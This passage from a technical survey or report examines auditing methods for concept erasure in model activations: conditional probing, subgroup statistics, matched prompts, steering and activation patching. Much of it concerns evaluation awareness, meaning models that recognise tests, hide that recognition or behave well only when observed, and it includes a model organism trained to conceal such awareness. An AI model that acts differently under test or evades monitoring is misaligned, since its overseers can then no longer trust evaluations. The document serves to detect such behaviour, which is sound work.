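When the label and the attribute are associated, hiding the attribute across the whole dataset conflicts with hiding it among examples that share a label. Suppose that 60% of the men in a dataset and 20% of the women are surgeons, and the rest are nurses. If the activations hide gender within each profession, a classifier that uses them labels the same share $a$ of male and female surgeons as surgeons, and the same share $b$ of male and female nurses. It then labels $0.6a+0.4b$ of the men and $0.2a+0.8b$ of the women as surgeons. If its output also has to be independent of gender across the whole dataset, these must be equal, which requires $a=b$ and makes the classifier useless for telling surgeons from nurses.

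*Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves this in general. If activations are independent of an attribute but still carry information about an associated label, they must depend on the attribute among people with the same label. Even a nonlinear eraser that worked perfectly on the biographies in the earlier experiments would leave some gender information for anyone who knew the profession, unless it also destroyed the information about profession.

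The linear version follows from splitting the covariance between the activations $H$ and the attribute $Z$:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(H,Z)=(1-q)\,c_0+q\,c_1+q(1-q)(\rho_1-\rho_0)(\mu_1-\mu_0).$$

Here $q$ is the share of examples with label 1. Among the examples with label $w$, $c_w$ is the covariance between activations and attribute, $\rho_w$ is the share with the attribute, and $\mu_w$ is the average activation vector. Global linear guarding makes the left side zero. We have $\rho_1\neq\rho_0$ if the label and the attribute are associated, and $\mu_1\neq\mu_0$ if a linear task signal survives. When both hold, the last term is not zero, so $c_0$ and $c_1$ cannot both be zero, and a linear probe can find the attribute in at least one group.

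An eraser can even create such a leak. Suppose one activation is 1 for surgeons and 0 for nurses, so it doesn't differ by gender within either profession. Its average is 0.6 for men and 0.2 for women. Subtracting 0.4 from every man's activation equalises the averages, but male surgeons are now at 0.6 and female surgeons at 1, while male nurses are at −0.4 and female nurses at 0. Anyone who knows a person's profession can then work out their gender from the activation. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* tested a published method for medical images that subtracts group differences in this way. The method raised the conditional AUROC of a neural-network attacker on all three image models, in one case from 0.803 to 0.946.

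LEACE can leave a conditional leak even when label and attribute are independent, because it removes at most one direction, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ may point in different directions.

The paper's eraser, TC-LEACE, removes both those directions and deliberately leaves the part of the covariance that comes from the label. The developer needs both sets of labels to fit the eraser, but then applies the same edit to every image without knowing the diagnosis. Eid and colleagues instead fitted one eraser per task class, so their receiver has to predict the class before it can choose an eraser.

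### What the attacks recovered

The table gives AUROCs on the radiographs for RAD-DINO, an image model trained on chest X-rays. The attacker in the second column also received the diagnosis.

| Eraser | Tube, all patients | Tube, within diagnosis | Pneumothorax, linear detector | Pneumothorax, neural detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.934 | 0.870 | 0.907 | 0.918 |
| LEACE | 0.804 | 0.771 | 0.731 | 0.897 |
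| TC-LEACE | 0.857 | 0.767 | 0.865 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, the attack on all patients scored 0.804, well below the ceiling of 0.886, and a linear probe on the fitting data scored exactly 0.5. The release would have passed both common audits. But within diagnoses, the attack still scored 0.771, with a 95% interval from 0.744 to 0.797, well above the paper's noise threshold of 0.578.

LEACE also worsened the linear detector's performance on pneumothorax, which erasure was supposed to leave unchanged, and the drop was much larger for treated patients. The detector's AUROC for separating treated pneumothoraces from images with neither the condition nor a tube fell from 0.949 before erasure to 0.614 after. For untreated pneumothoraces, it fell only from 0.886 to 0.808.

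TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of the linear detector's loss and left about as much conditional leakage as LEACE. An audit that only tested the attack on all patients would have rated TC-LEACE as leakier (0.857, compared with 0.804 for LEACE), because it keeps the association that can be inferred from the diagnosis anyway. Neither eraser protects much against a neural network. Against linear attackers, TC-LEACE worked as designed when the developer fitted it on the same images that were released. The attackers' AUROC within the two diagnosis groups was 0.502 and 0.483, compared with 0.564 and 0.530 for LEACE. On new patients, TC-LEACE was slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it had only about 100 images with a tube but no pneumothorax from which to estimate one of its two directions.

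On the 85 pairs of face attributes, the average conditional AUROC after LEACE was between 0.860 and 0.900 across the four image models, and 91.5% to 97.3% of the original conditional leakage remained. But the subgroup analysis added little to an ordinary nonlinear attack. Its AUROC differed from the attack's by about 0.003 on average, and by 0.008 to 0.010 in the most strongly associated third of the pairs. Most of the pairs were only weakly associated, and TC-LEACE's advantage also appeared only in the strongly associated ones. Support for subgroup testing therefore comes mainly from the radiographs, which are a single pair of variables, and from the theorem.

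### Separate probes for each group

The auditor needs either a separate probe for each group or a nonlinear probe that receives the group label as an extra input. A linear probe given the label still applies the same weights to the activations in every group, so it fails on the exclusive-or, where the same activation means opposite things for coding prompts and other prompts.

Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, trained a separate linear probe for each task class. They had set every eraser's strength so that an ordinary linear probe scored below 55% balanced accuracy. The table shows other probes' results after LEACE.

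| Dataset | Task label | Erased variable | Linear probes within classes | Neural probe on everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Land or water background | 86.2% | 87.3% |
| Bias in Bios | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 97.5% | 99.0% |
| DIAL-Mention | Tweet mentions a user | Dialect | 69.1% | 77.6% |
| Jigsaw | Toxic comment | Comment mentions gender or sexuality | 66.7% | 68.0% |

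Three of the four test sets are balanced so that the label doesn't help predict the erased variable. The exception is Bias in Bios, where profession and gender agree 88% of the time. Pont and Garth seem to have pooled the two classes' predictions before scoring them, so part of that 97.5% could come from imputation.

The neural probe recovered slightly more information than the within-class probes on every dataset, so an auditor who already uses strong nonlinear probes would have caught all four failures. But the neural probe did not always do better when the eraser was nonlinear. After erasure with KRaM, it scored 55.7% on Jigsaw, while the linear within-class probes scored 61.4%, so neither kind of probe can replace the other.

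Training a separate probe for each value of the known variable is impractical when there are many values, as with prompt length. For such cases, Hewitt and colleagues proposed conditional probing. The auditor trains one probe on the known variable alone and another on that variable together with the activations, then subtracts the first score from the second. Comparing a probe on the known variable with one on the activations alone can mislead, because activations that contain only information missing from the known variable may score lower but still add a lot. For the reason given earlier, the second probe should be nonlinear.

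### Choosing the groups

The groups should be based on information that an attacker, or the rest of the model, will have. For a language model, the obvious first choice is the task label, then properties such as topic, language and the tools the model can use. Each group must contain both values of the target variable. Grouping prompts by their source benchmark, for instance, would not work because those groups would contain only tests.

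Combining properties quickly increases the number of subgroups, and *meval* (2025), a toolbox for analysing model performance, warns that some of them will be very small. Five yes/no properties define 242 subgroups if each property may also be left unspecified. Before seeing any scores, the auditor should write a short list of subgroups to test, starting with those in which leakage would do the most harm. A subgroup found by searching through a probe's results can be added to the list, but it must be scored on new data.

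### Small groups

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* set minimum sample sizes in advance. Within each label, an eraser needed at least 50 training examples of each attribute value, and the radiograph test data needed at least 20 of each. The face test data needed at least 100 images for every combination of label and attribute, which excluded 15 of the 100 planned pairs.

Small groups can also lead to a worse choice of probe. In each fold, only one to nine of the radiographs used to select the attacker showed a tube but no pneumothorax. That was too few for a conditional AUROC, so the paper used the overall AUROC instead. On two other image models, this method sometimes selected a linear attacker over a better neural one. The reported conditional AUROCs were 0.671 and 0.648, although the neural attacker alone reached 0.723 and 0.731.

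Standard confidence intervals are unreliable at these sizes. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found in simulations that its large-sample test was poorly calibrated in very small groups and that its intervals were too narrow. *meval* switches to Newcombe's method for AUROC intervals when a group has 50 examples or fewer.

Many tools for subgroup analysis are built to avoid false alarms, which is the wrong priority for a removal audit. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) scores unfairness by the distance from zero to the nearest end of the confidence interval, so a group whose interval includes zero scores zero. This is sensible during training, where it helps keep the model from fitting noise. In a removal audit, it would make any group too small to measure appear to have no leakage. The auditor should instead use the far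 end of the interval, which is the largest leakage consistent with the data, and call the group unresolved if that exceeds the margin.

Merging small groups is risky because opposite signals can cancel, as in exclusive-or. Training a probe for each group and averaging the scores is safer, and collecting more data from the small groups themselves is better still. deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, calculates that if an auditor samples at random from ordinary use, a guarantee for a group that makes up 1% of cases takes 100 times as many samples as it would if the auditor sampled only from that group.

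### Many groups at once

Whether testing many groups requires a correction depends on the claim. If the developer claims that leakage is below the margin in every group, each group has to pass its own test and no correction is needed, as with layers.

To certify some groups when others fail, an auditor needs bounds that hold for all groups at once. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, compute such bounds by resampling the test data many times and recording the largest error across groups each time. They give tiny groups less weight because their errors would otherwise dominate the maximum. A simpler and usually stricter method is to divide the 5% error rate by the number of groups.

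Claims to have found leakage also need a correction for the number of tests. With 20 independent groups and no leakage, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 64%. The Holm correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. If a corrected value would be lower than the one before it, it is raised to match. On the faces, TC-LEACE appeared to reduce the damage to the task for all four image models, with uncorrected p-values from 0.014 to 0.039. After correction for 12 tests, they ranged from 0.056 to 0.109, and the paper counted the hypothesis as unsupported.

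Cherian and Candès use a looser standard for flagging groups than for certifying them, because a false certificate does more harm. When they examined COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts reoffending, in 58 groups of defendants, they allowed about 10% of the flagged groups to be false alarms. An auditor can flag groups under a similarly loose standard and then retest them on new data.

*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compares each group with everyone outside it. This comparison finds groups that differ from the rest, but it would miss a variable that leaked equally in all groups. A removal audit should therefore compare probe accuracy in each group with chance.

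### An illustration with a rare context

In this example with invented numbers, a developer claims to have removed information about whether a prompt is a test from a model's activations. The auditor is most worried about prompts that let the model change its own monitoring settings, which make up 1% of tests and 1% of deployment prompts. If a probe could be right 90% of the time on these prompts and 50% of the time on all others, its overall accuracy would be 50.4%. With 100,000 prompts split evenly between tests and deployment, the model would pass an audit that allows a margin of one percentage point above chance.

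A test on 100 balanced prompts from the rare context would expose the leak, since a probe would almost never get 90 right by guessing. The auditor should also train a separate probe on prompts from that context, because they would make up only 1% of a mixed training set and a probe trained on that set might never learn the signal.

Showing that there is no leak takes more data. To have an 80% chance of confirming that the accuracy of a probe at chance is below 55% in this context, the auditor needs about 620 test prompts. Finding that many by random sampling would mean going through 62,000 prompts, so it makes sense to collect them deliberately, provided they resemble the real ones.

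The context alone might also reveal that a prompt is a test. Suppose the context occurs in 5% of tests and 0.5% of deployment prompts, and tests and deployment prompts are equally common overall. Classifying all prompts by whether they have this context gives an AUROC of just 0.52, but 91% of the prompts that have it are tests. A model that recognises the context could predict "test" there and usually be right, even if an eraser had removed everything else that distinguishes tests from deployment. To prevent this, the developer would have to change the mix of test prompts.

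## Testing whether the model still acts on the variable

A model can carry a readable variable that it ignores, and it can act on a variable that the auditor's probe cannot read.

Suppose a model refuses a request when $r+0\cdot t>0.5$, where $r$ is the harmfulness of the request on a scale from 0 to 1, and $t$ is +1 in tests and −1 in deployment. A linear probe predicts $t$ with 100% accuracy, so the model fails a probe audit, even though changing $t$ never changes its decision.

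For the opposite case, take the two activations $a$ and $b$ from the earlier example, where a prompt is a test when $ab=1$. Two ReLU units in the next layer can compute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-a-b)=|a+b|,$$

which is 2 for every test prompt and 0 for every deployment prompt. If the model refuses whenever this sum exceeds 1, it refuses in every test and never in deployment. The best linear probe on $a$ and $b$ still gives each prompt a 50% probability of being a test, so the model passes a linear audit of that layer although its behaviour depends entirely on the variable.

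A probe can also find the right answer in a real model's activations when the model outputs a wrong one. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave the small open model Pythia-1.4B a list of six names, each paired with a task, then asked which task belonged to one of them. The fully trained model answered 272 of 400 questions incorrectly, but a probe on its activations picked the right task for 225 of those 272.

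### Evaluation awareness

If a model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, the results can overstate how safe it is in deployment. Anthropic withheld Claude Haiku 4.5's results on blackmail and similar scenarios because the model often wrote that it was in a test, and Anthropic did not trust the results to represent real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025). Developers would have more reason to trust such results if they could show that the model did not recognise the tests, or if they could suppress that recognition.

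The simplest measure is how often a model mentions the test unprompted. Fortune (2025) reported a rate of about 13% in an automated assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5. But this rate can fall while recognition rises. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites figures for two successive Anthropic models from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, while unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Similarly, in writing about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the outside evaluator METR (2026) said that seeing much less bad behaviour in future models could make it more concerned, because the models might have learned to evade detection.

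Probes don't rely on what the model writes. Like Nguyen and colleagues, Heidari and colleagues built their probes from average differences in activations. They used 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair telling the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The probes reached an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of each of the six models.

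Another language model also rated 3,000 responses from each model for signs of awareness. The rank correlation between this rating and the probe's score stayed below 0.19 at every layer. However, at least 93.9% of each model's responses were rated zero, so there was very little variation for the probe to predict.

### When the probe reads the format

If all the test prompts are benchmark questions and all the deployment prompts are chats, a probe can separate them by format alone. A developer who erased the format information could then reduce the probe's accuracy to chance without affecting the model's ability to recognize tests.

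To separate format from purpose, the auditor needs test and deployment prompts, each in both benchmark format and casual wording. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, used 5,733 such prompts, compiled by Viliana Devbunova. They first asked open models to classify ordinary chat transcripts as evaluation or deployment, and the best AUROC was 0.714. With format and purpose separated, the best was 0.622. Instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508. It classified over 90% of the benchmark-style tests correctly, but almost none of the benchmark-style deployment prompts.

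Those scores come from the models' answers, but Devbunova had found the same problem in probes. Probes trained on benchmarks and chats mainly tracked format. When the training data separated format from purpose, the probes recovered a signal about purpose.

The four-group design can produce a misleading chance score if the auditor uses it only for testing. With groups of equal size, a probe that has learned format instead of the variable is right on two groups and wrong on the other two, so it scores exactly 50%. The auditor should also train the probe on all four groups.

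### Six measures that barely agree

Nayan and colleagues studied 37 open models from seven families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and compared six measures of evaluation awareness. These included:

- how well a model classifies transcripts;
- how well it does so when format and purpose are separated;
- how well a probe reads the distinction from its activations;
- how much rewording the prompts changes its answers;
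- how much its compliance with harmful requests changes when the prompt calls the situation hypothetical, real or graded.

Of the 15 pairs among the six measures, only one had a significant rank correlation. Models that were better at recognising tests when classifying transcripts changed their compliance less when a harmful request was framed differently (−0.79), and model size did not explain this. Transcript classification had no significant correlation with the probe's score (−0.11) or with classification once format and purpose were separated (−0.18).

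Each correlation used 32 to 36 models. With 35, a correlation has to reach about 0.33 to be significant at the 5% level, so the tests may have missed some weak relationships. Many of the small models also scored near chance, which lowers correlations. But if all six measures tested the same ability, most of the correlations should have been much higher. A developer who brings one measure down to chance has therefore shown little about the other five.

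### A model that marks when it recognises a test

To check a probe meant to detect evaluation awareness, an auditor would ideally know whether the model recognised each prompt as a test. Knowing the prompt's source is not enough, because a model can mistake a benchmark question for an ordinary request.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* provides such labels for one model. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models that add the sign § to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained the model to leave the sign and any mention of tests out of its reasoning, but to keep the sign in its answers.

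The table shows how often the sign appeared when the system prompt identified the model as a member of that family, and what happened when the prompt also described the situation.

| Prompts | No description | "Evaluation" | "Deployment" | "Not an evaluation" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 98.3% | 0.1% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
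| WildChat (real user conversations) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 7.6% | 0.2% |

Statements about evaluation strongly affect the sign, so it doesn't depend only on question format. Without such a statement, exam-like questions trigger it far more often than suspicious requests do.

The researchers then tested ten linear probes, built on the original model, on activations from before the sign appeared. The best had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four sets of prompts. It scored 0.794 on the user conversations but 0.512 on a benchmark for studying evaluation awareness. Another probe reached 0.931 on a set of reasoning tasks, but in those tasks the first word of the prompt, "Answer" or "Make", predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973.

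These results show that a probe can separate prompts labelled "user" from prompts labelled "evaluator" and still fail to detect recognition in individual cases. The activations may still contain the information, because none of the probes was trained on the sign. An auditor can use the model as a positive control by checking whether a proposed probe predicts the sign before relying on that probe's chance score elsewhere.

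### What developers have reported

Recent reports mostly describe models as having evaluation awareness. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, it wrote that the model's internal representations "appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage", and that this had so far had only modest effects on behaviour. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort.

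Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) described a search for awareness that the model had not put into words. The researchers used a natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation vector into a written description. In one simulated conversation, the model spent many months supporting a user who had become dependent on it. Nobody mentioned graders, but the descriptions included "reward-model scoring example". The activations came from an early version of the model, and Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged the transcripts as concerning, so the findings do not show how often such descriptions would appear in ordinary use.

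Anthropic has also tried to suppress models' recognition that they are being tested. In one experiment, this made Claude Sonnet 4.5 mention tests less often. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the researchers weakened internal features that responded to artificial-looking scenarios, and that the model then misbehaved more in some cases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes similar experiments. A summary titled *Evaluation Awareness* reports that suppressing directions for test awareness and related concepts made the model more cooperative with misuse and harmful system prompts, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation.

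None of these claims relies on a near-chance probe alone. In the suppression experiments, Anthropic intervened on the model and measured what it wrote and how it behaved. Researchers studying other variables, such as the hazardous knowledge in the WMDP audit, have inferred from a failed probe that the model lacks the information.

### Matched inputs

An auditor can test behaviour directly with pairs of prompts that differ only in the variable. One version might state that the request comes from a real user and the other that it is part of an evaluation. The auditor runs both versions, several times each if the model's answers vary, and compares how often the behaviour of interest occurs. Running some pairs of identical prompts shows how large a difference noise alone can produce.

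Nayan and colleagues used this design with harmful requests on 35 models. Average compliance was 18.0% for the original requests, 13.2% when the prompt stated that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it stated that the situation was real. Stating that the situation was real had a slightly larger effect, so much of the change may come from adding any serious statement. An auditor should therefore compare the two altered prompts with each other as well as with the original, since the first two figures alone could suggest that the models behaved better because they were being tested.

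The scoring method also affected the results. Nayan and colleagues tested 140 combinations of model and framing. They found a significant effect in 21 when a language model judged the responses, but in only 1 when they scored the responses with a list of keywords.

Matched prompts state different values of the variable, but the model may infer the same value from both. In the table above, adding "deployment" lowered the sign's frequency on MMLU only from 99.7% to 98.3%, while "not an evaluation" lowered it to 0.1%. A company can test a deployed model, so the word "deployment" does not rule out a test. An auditor who compared "evaluation" with "deployment" on these questions would see almost no difference and might wrongly conclude that the variable does not affect the model's behavior.

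An auditor who compares only the model's top answers can also miss an effect. Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example in which a variable $Z$ is 0 or 1 and the model's scores for two answers are 0 and $Z-2$. The first answer always has the higher score, so the top answer never changes. But if the model samples from the softmax of these scores, it gives the second answer 12% of the time when $Z=0$ and 27% when $Z=1$. The auditor should compare probabilities where possible, and otherwise sample many answers.

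A model whose behaviour is unchanged on the tested prompts may still hold the variable and use it on other prompts, or use it too rarely for the test to detect. If a model misbehaves once in 100,000 deployment prompts and never in tests, an audit with 10,000 pairs has less than a 10% chance of including a single case. Anthropic tests whether its models can deliberately take an action at such low rates.

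### Steering

Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs. To check whether the model still acts on the information that it is being tested, the auditor takes the difference between its average activations in testing and in deployment, scales it to a chosen length, and adds or subtracts it at one or more layers. If behaviour shifts, the auditor repeats the experiment with random directions of the same length to measure how much of the shift comes from disturbance alone, since any large enough disturbance can change what a model does.

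When Nayan and colleagues steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at three layers, the attack success rate on 200 harmful requests changed by 7.5 percentage points. The model became safer when steered towards "deployment" and less safe when steered towards "evaluation", the opposite of what one would expect from a model that behaves well only when tested. Steering in random directions had no such effect. In three other models, steering a single layer changed very little, so an auditor who tried only one layer could have missed the effect.

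A direction that fails as a probe can still steer the model. Just before the model's reasoning began, one of the ready-made directions predicted the sign § with a median AUROC of 0.485. Adding the same direction at six layers raised the sign's frequency on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and subtracting it lowered the frequency to 0.2%.

Successful steering does not show that the unmodified model uses the direction, as Ravulapalli and Chadha point out. It also doesn't show that the variable is present, because the auditor has just inserted it. In a model that a developer has edited, steering tests only whether the later layers would still respond if some of the variable got through.

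A failed attempt to control a model's output by changing its activations is also inconclusive evidence that the model no longer holds the information. In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) could control whether language models wrote singular or plural verbs by changing the activations along one direction. The same approach did not control grammatical gender in French, although a model that writes correct French must use gender somehow.

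Steering can also damage abilities unrelated to the variable. When Pythia-1.4B was about to answer wrongly, Ravulapalli and Chadha used a probe to identify the right task and steered the model towards it. Early in training, this corrected 56 of 298 errors, while steering in a random direction corrected 12. But accuracy across all questions fell from 25.5% to 23.8%, because steering also made some correct answers wrong. By the end of training, the same method raised accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3%. Heidari and colleagues found that strong steering made Qwen3-32B return empty responses, which a careless auditor might count as an absence of bad behaviour.

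A more serious problem is that a direction can affect two things at once. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for individual neurons that were unusually active or inactive when a model wrote about being tested. They fixed 5,000 of these neurons at their average values from other text. The share of responses that mentioned a test had ranged from 12.6% to 51.8%, depending on the model and benchmark, and it fell to at most 1.4%. Changing random neurons had little effect.

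In QwQ-32B, one of the models, refusals of harmful requests also fell, even in responses that never mentioned a test. The loss of written remarks about being tested explained only 4% to 10% of the drop. The chosen neurons also contributed directly to refusal, and when the researchers preserved that contribution, about half of the lost refusals returned. So when suppressing evaluation awareness makes a model misbehave more, as happened with Sonnet 4.5, part of the reason may be that the intervention weakened refusal.

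Comparing against random directions does not rule out this mistake. In a space of 4,000 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with the refusal direction, so steering along it barely affects refusal. The auditor should also measure refusal and general ability during steering, and repeat the experiment with the refusal component removed from the steering direction.

Random controls are still necessary when a probe measures the intervention's success. Before QwQ-32B began to reason, changing 30,000 of the chosen neurons lowered its score on a probe for evaluation awareness by 1.98, but changing 30,000 random neurons lowered it by 1.07. More than half of the 1.98 drop could therefore have come from changing that many neurons, regardless of which ones.

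### Activation patching

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. It uses activations that the model actually produced, while steering adds an artificial direction. To find out whether a model acts on "this is a test", an auditor can proceed as follows:

1. Write a test version and a deployment version of a prompt, with the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on both, and save the activations from the test version.
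3. Run the deployment version again, replacing the activations at one layer and a few chosen tokens with the saved ones.
4. Measure how far the behaviour moves towards that of the test version.
5. Repeat for other layers and tokens, and with activations from unrelated prompts as a control.

Suppose the model refuses 60% of requests in the test version and 20% in the deployment version. If patching raises refusals from 20% to 50%, the patched activations account for three quarters of the difference. The auditor can then repeat the experiment with the eraser on. If patching no longer has an effect, the activations left after erasure at those tokens do not affect this behaviour on their own.

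Tokens that have no effect when patched one at a time may still have an effect together, for example if the later layers respond only when two tokens both carry the signal. Patching every token at once doesn't solve this, because the rest of the run would then largely repeat the test version. The auditor should therefore try groups of tokens, though there are too many combinations to test them all.

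For knowledge stored in the weights, the auditor can patch between models. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, used three versions of the same model. The original had learned some invented facts, the unlearned version was supposed to have forgotten them, and the retrained version had never seen them. Their test works in four steps:

1. Give the original model a question together with its correct answer, and record the log-probability of each answer token.
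2. At one layer, replace the activations that predict the answer with those of the retrained model, and measure the average drop in log-probability, $\Delta_{\text{never taught}}$.
3. Do the same with activations from the unlearned model to get $\Delta_{\text{unlearned}}$.
4. Divide the second drop by the first, and limit the result to the range from 0 to 1.

The ratio at each layer is therefore

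$$\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{unlearned}}}{\Delta_{\text{never taught}}},\,0,\,1\right).$$

A value of 0 means that the original model can still recover the fact from the unlearned model's activations, and 1 means that those activations help it no more than the retrained model's activations do. The final score averages over the layers where $\Delta_{\text{never taught}}$ exceeds 0.05, with more weight on layers where it is larger.

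In one example, where the answer was "historical fiction", the retrained model's activations at layer 13 lowered the answer's log-probability by 1.299, while the unlearned model's lowered it by only 0.299, a ratio of 0.23. The score over all layers was 0.209, so most of the information was still usable. A fixed readout, which applies an output layer directly to the activations of earlier layers, gave a score of 0.801, which would suggest that the fact was mostly gone. The unlearning method had changed how the model represented the fact, so the fixed readout mostly missed it, but the original model's remaining layers could still use it.

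Patching also did better than the fixed readout when Lee and colleagues tested how well each score separated 30 models that had learned the facts from 30 that had not, with an AUROC of 0.971 compared with 0.927. They then applied patching to 150 unlearned models and found that scores could vary widely within a single model. One model, trained to answer "I don't know", averaged 0.624 on yes/no questions but below 0.05 on every other kind, such as questions about names and book titles, and the difference isn't visible in its overall average of 0.076.

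Patching shows whether the original model can use the activations, not whether the unlearned model does. Because of the upper limit of 1, it cannot distinguish a model that has forgotten a fact from one whose activations are too damaged for anything to use, so the auditor also has to check the model's other abilities. A fact that the weights still store but that never reaches the activations would look erased, and only a retraining test might reveal that it is still there. Lee and colleagues validated the method on one benchmark of invented facts with short answers.

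The full score also needs a retrained model, which rarely exists for knowledge from pretraining. Without one, the auditor can still run the third step and use it to compare unlearned models. This ranked the 150 models almost the same way as the full score (a correlation of 0.994), but it gave no fixed value for complete forgetting.

### Why probes are still worth running

All three tests depend on the auditor choosing the right behaviour to measure. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and the auditor has not found a prompt that the model mistakes for real use, the auditor will see the same good behaviour on every prompt. A probe can reveal that the model distinguishes tests from deployment before the auditor knows how the model might act on that distinction.

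Nayan and colleagues reworded questions that asked models whether a situation was a test or deployment. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, but probes trained on the activations for the original wording still had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the new wording. Someone who looked only at the model's answers might have wrongly concluded that it could no longer tell the two apart. In nearly all of the models studied, a probe separated tests from deployment better than the model's answers did.

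Probes also take little computation. A linear probe on 4,000 activations needs about 8,000 arithmetic operations, while a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 54 billion to process one token. An auditor can therefore run probes on every layer and on large samples of real traffic, where no matched version of each prompt exists. Steering and patching require new runs of the model for every direction, layer and group of tokens.

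However, even a probe that does little computation may detect only information that is already evident from the text. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, trained a probe to predict whether a model's answer to a mathematics problem was correct. It had an AUROC of 0.81, but a classifier that used only eleven features of the text reached 0.77 to 0.78. Two probes that read the same activations but were trained differently also ranked two kinds of reasoning failure in opposite orders. An auditor whose probe detects "this is a test" should therefore check whether the wording alone predicts it equally well, then use matched inputs, steering or patching to find out whether the model acts on it.
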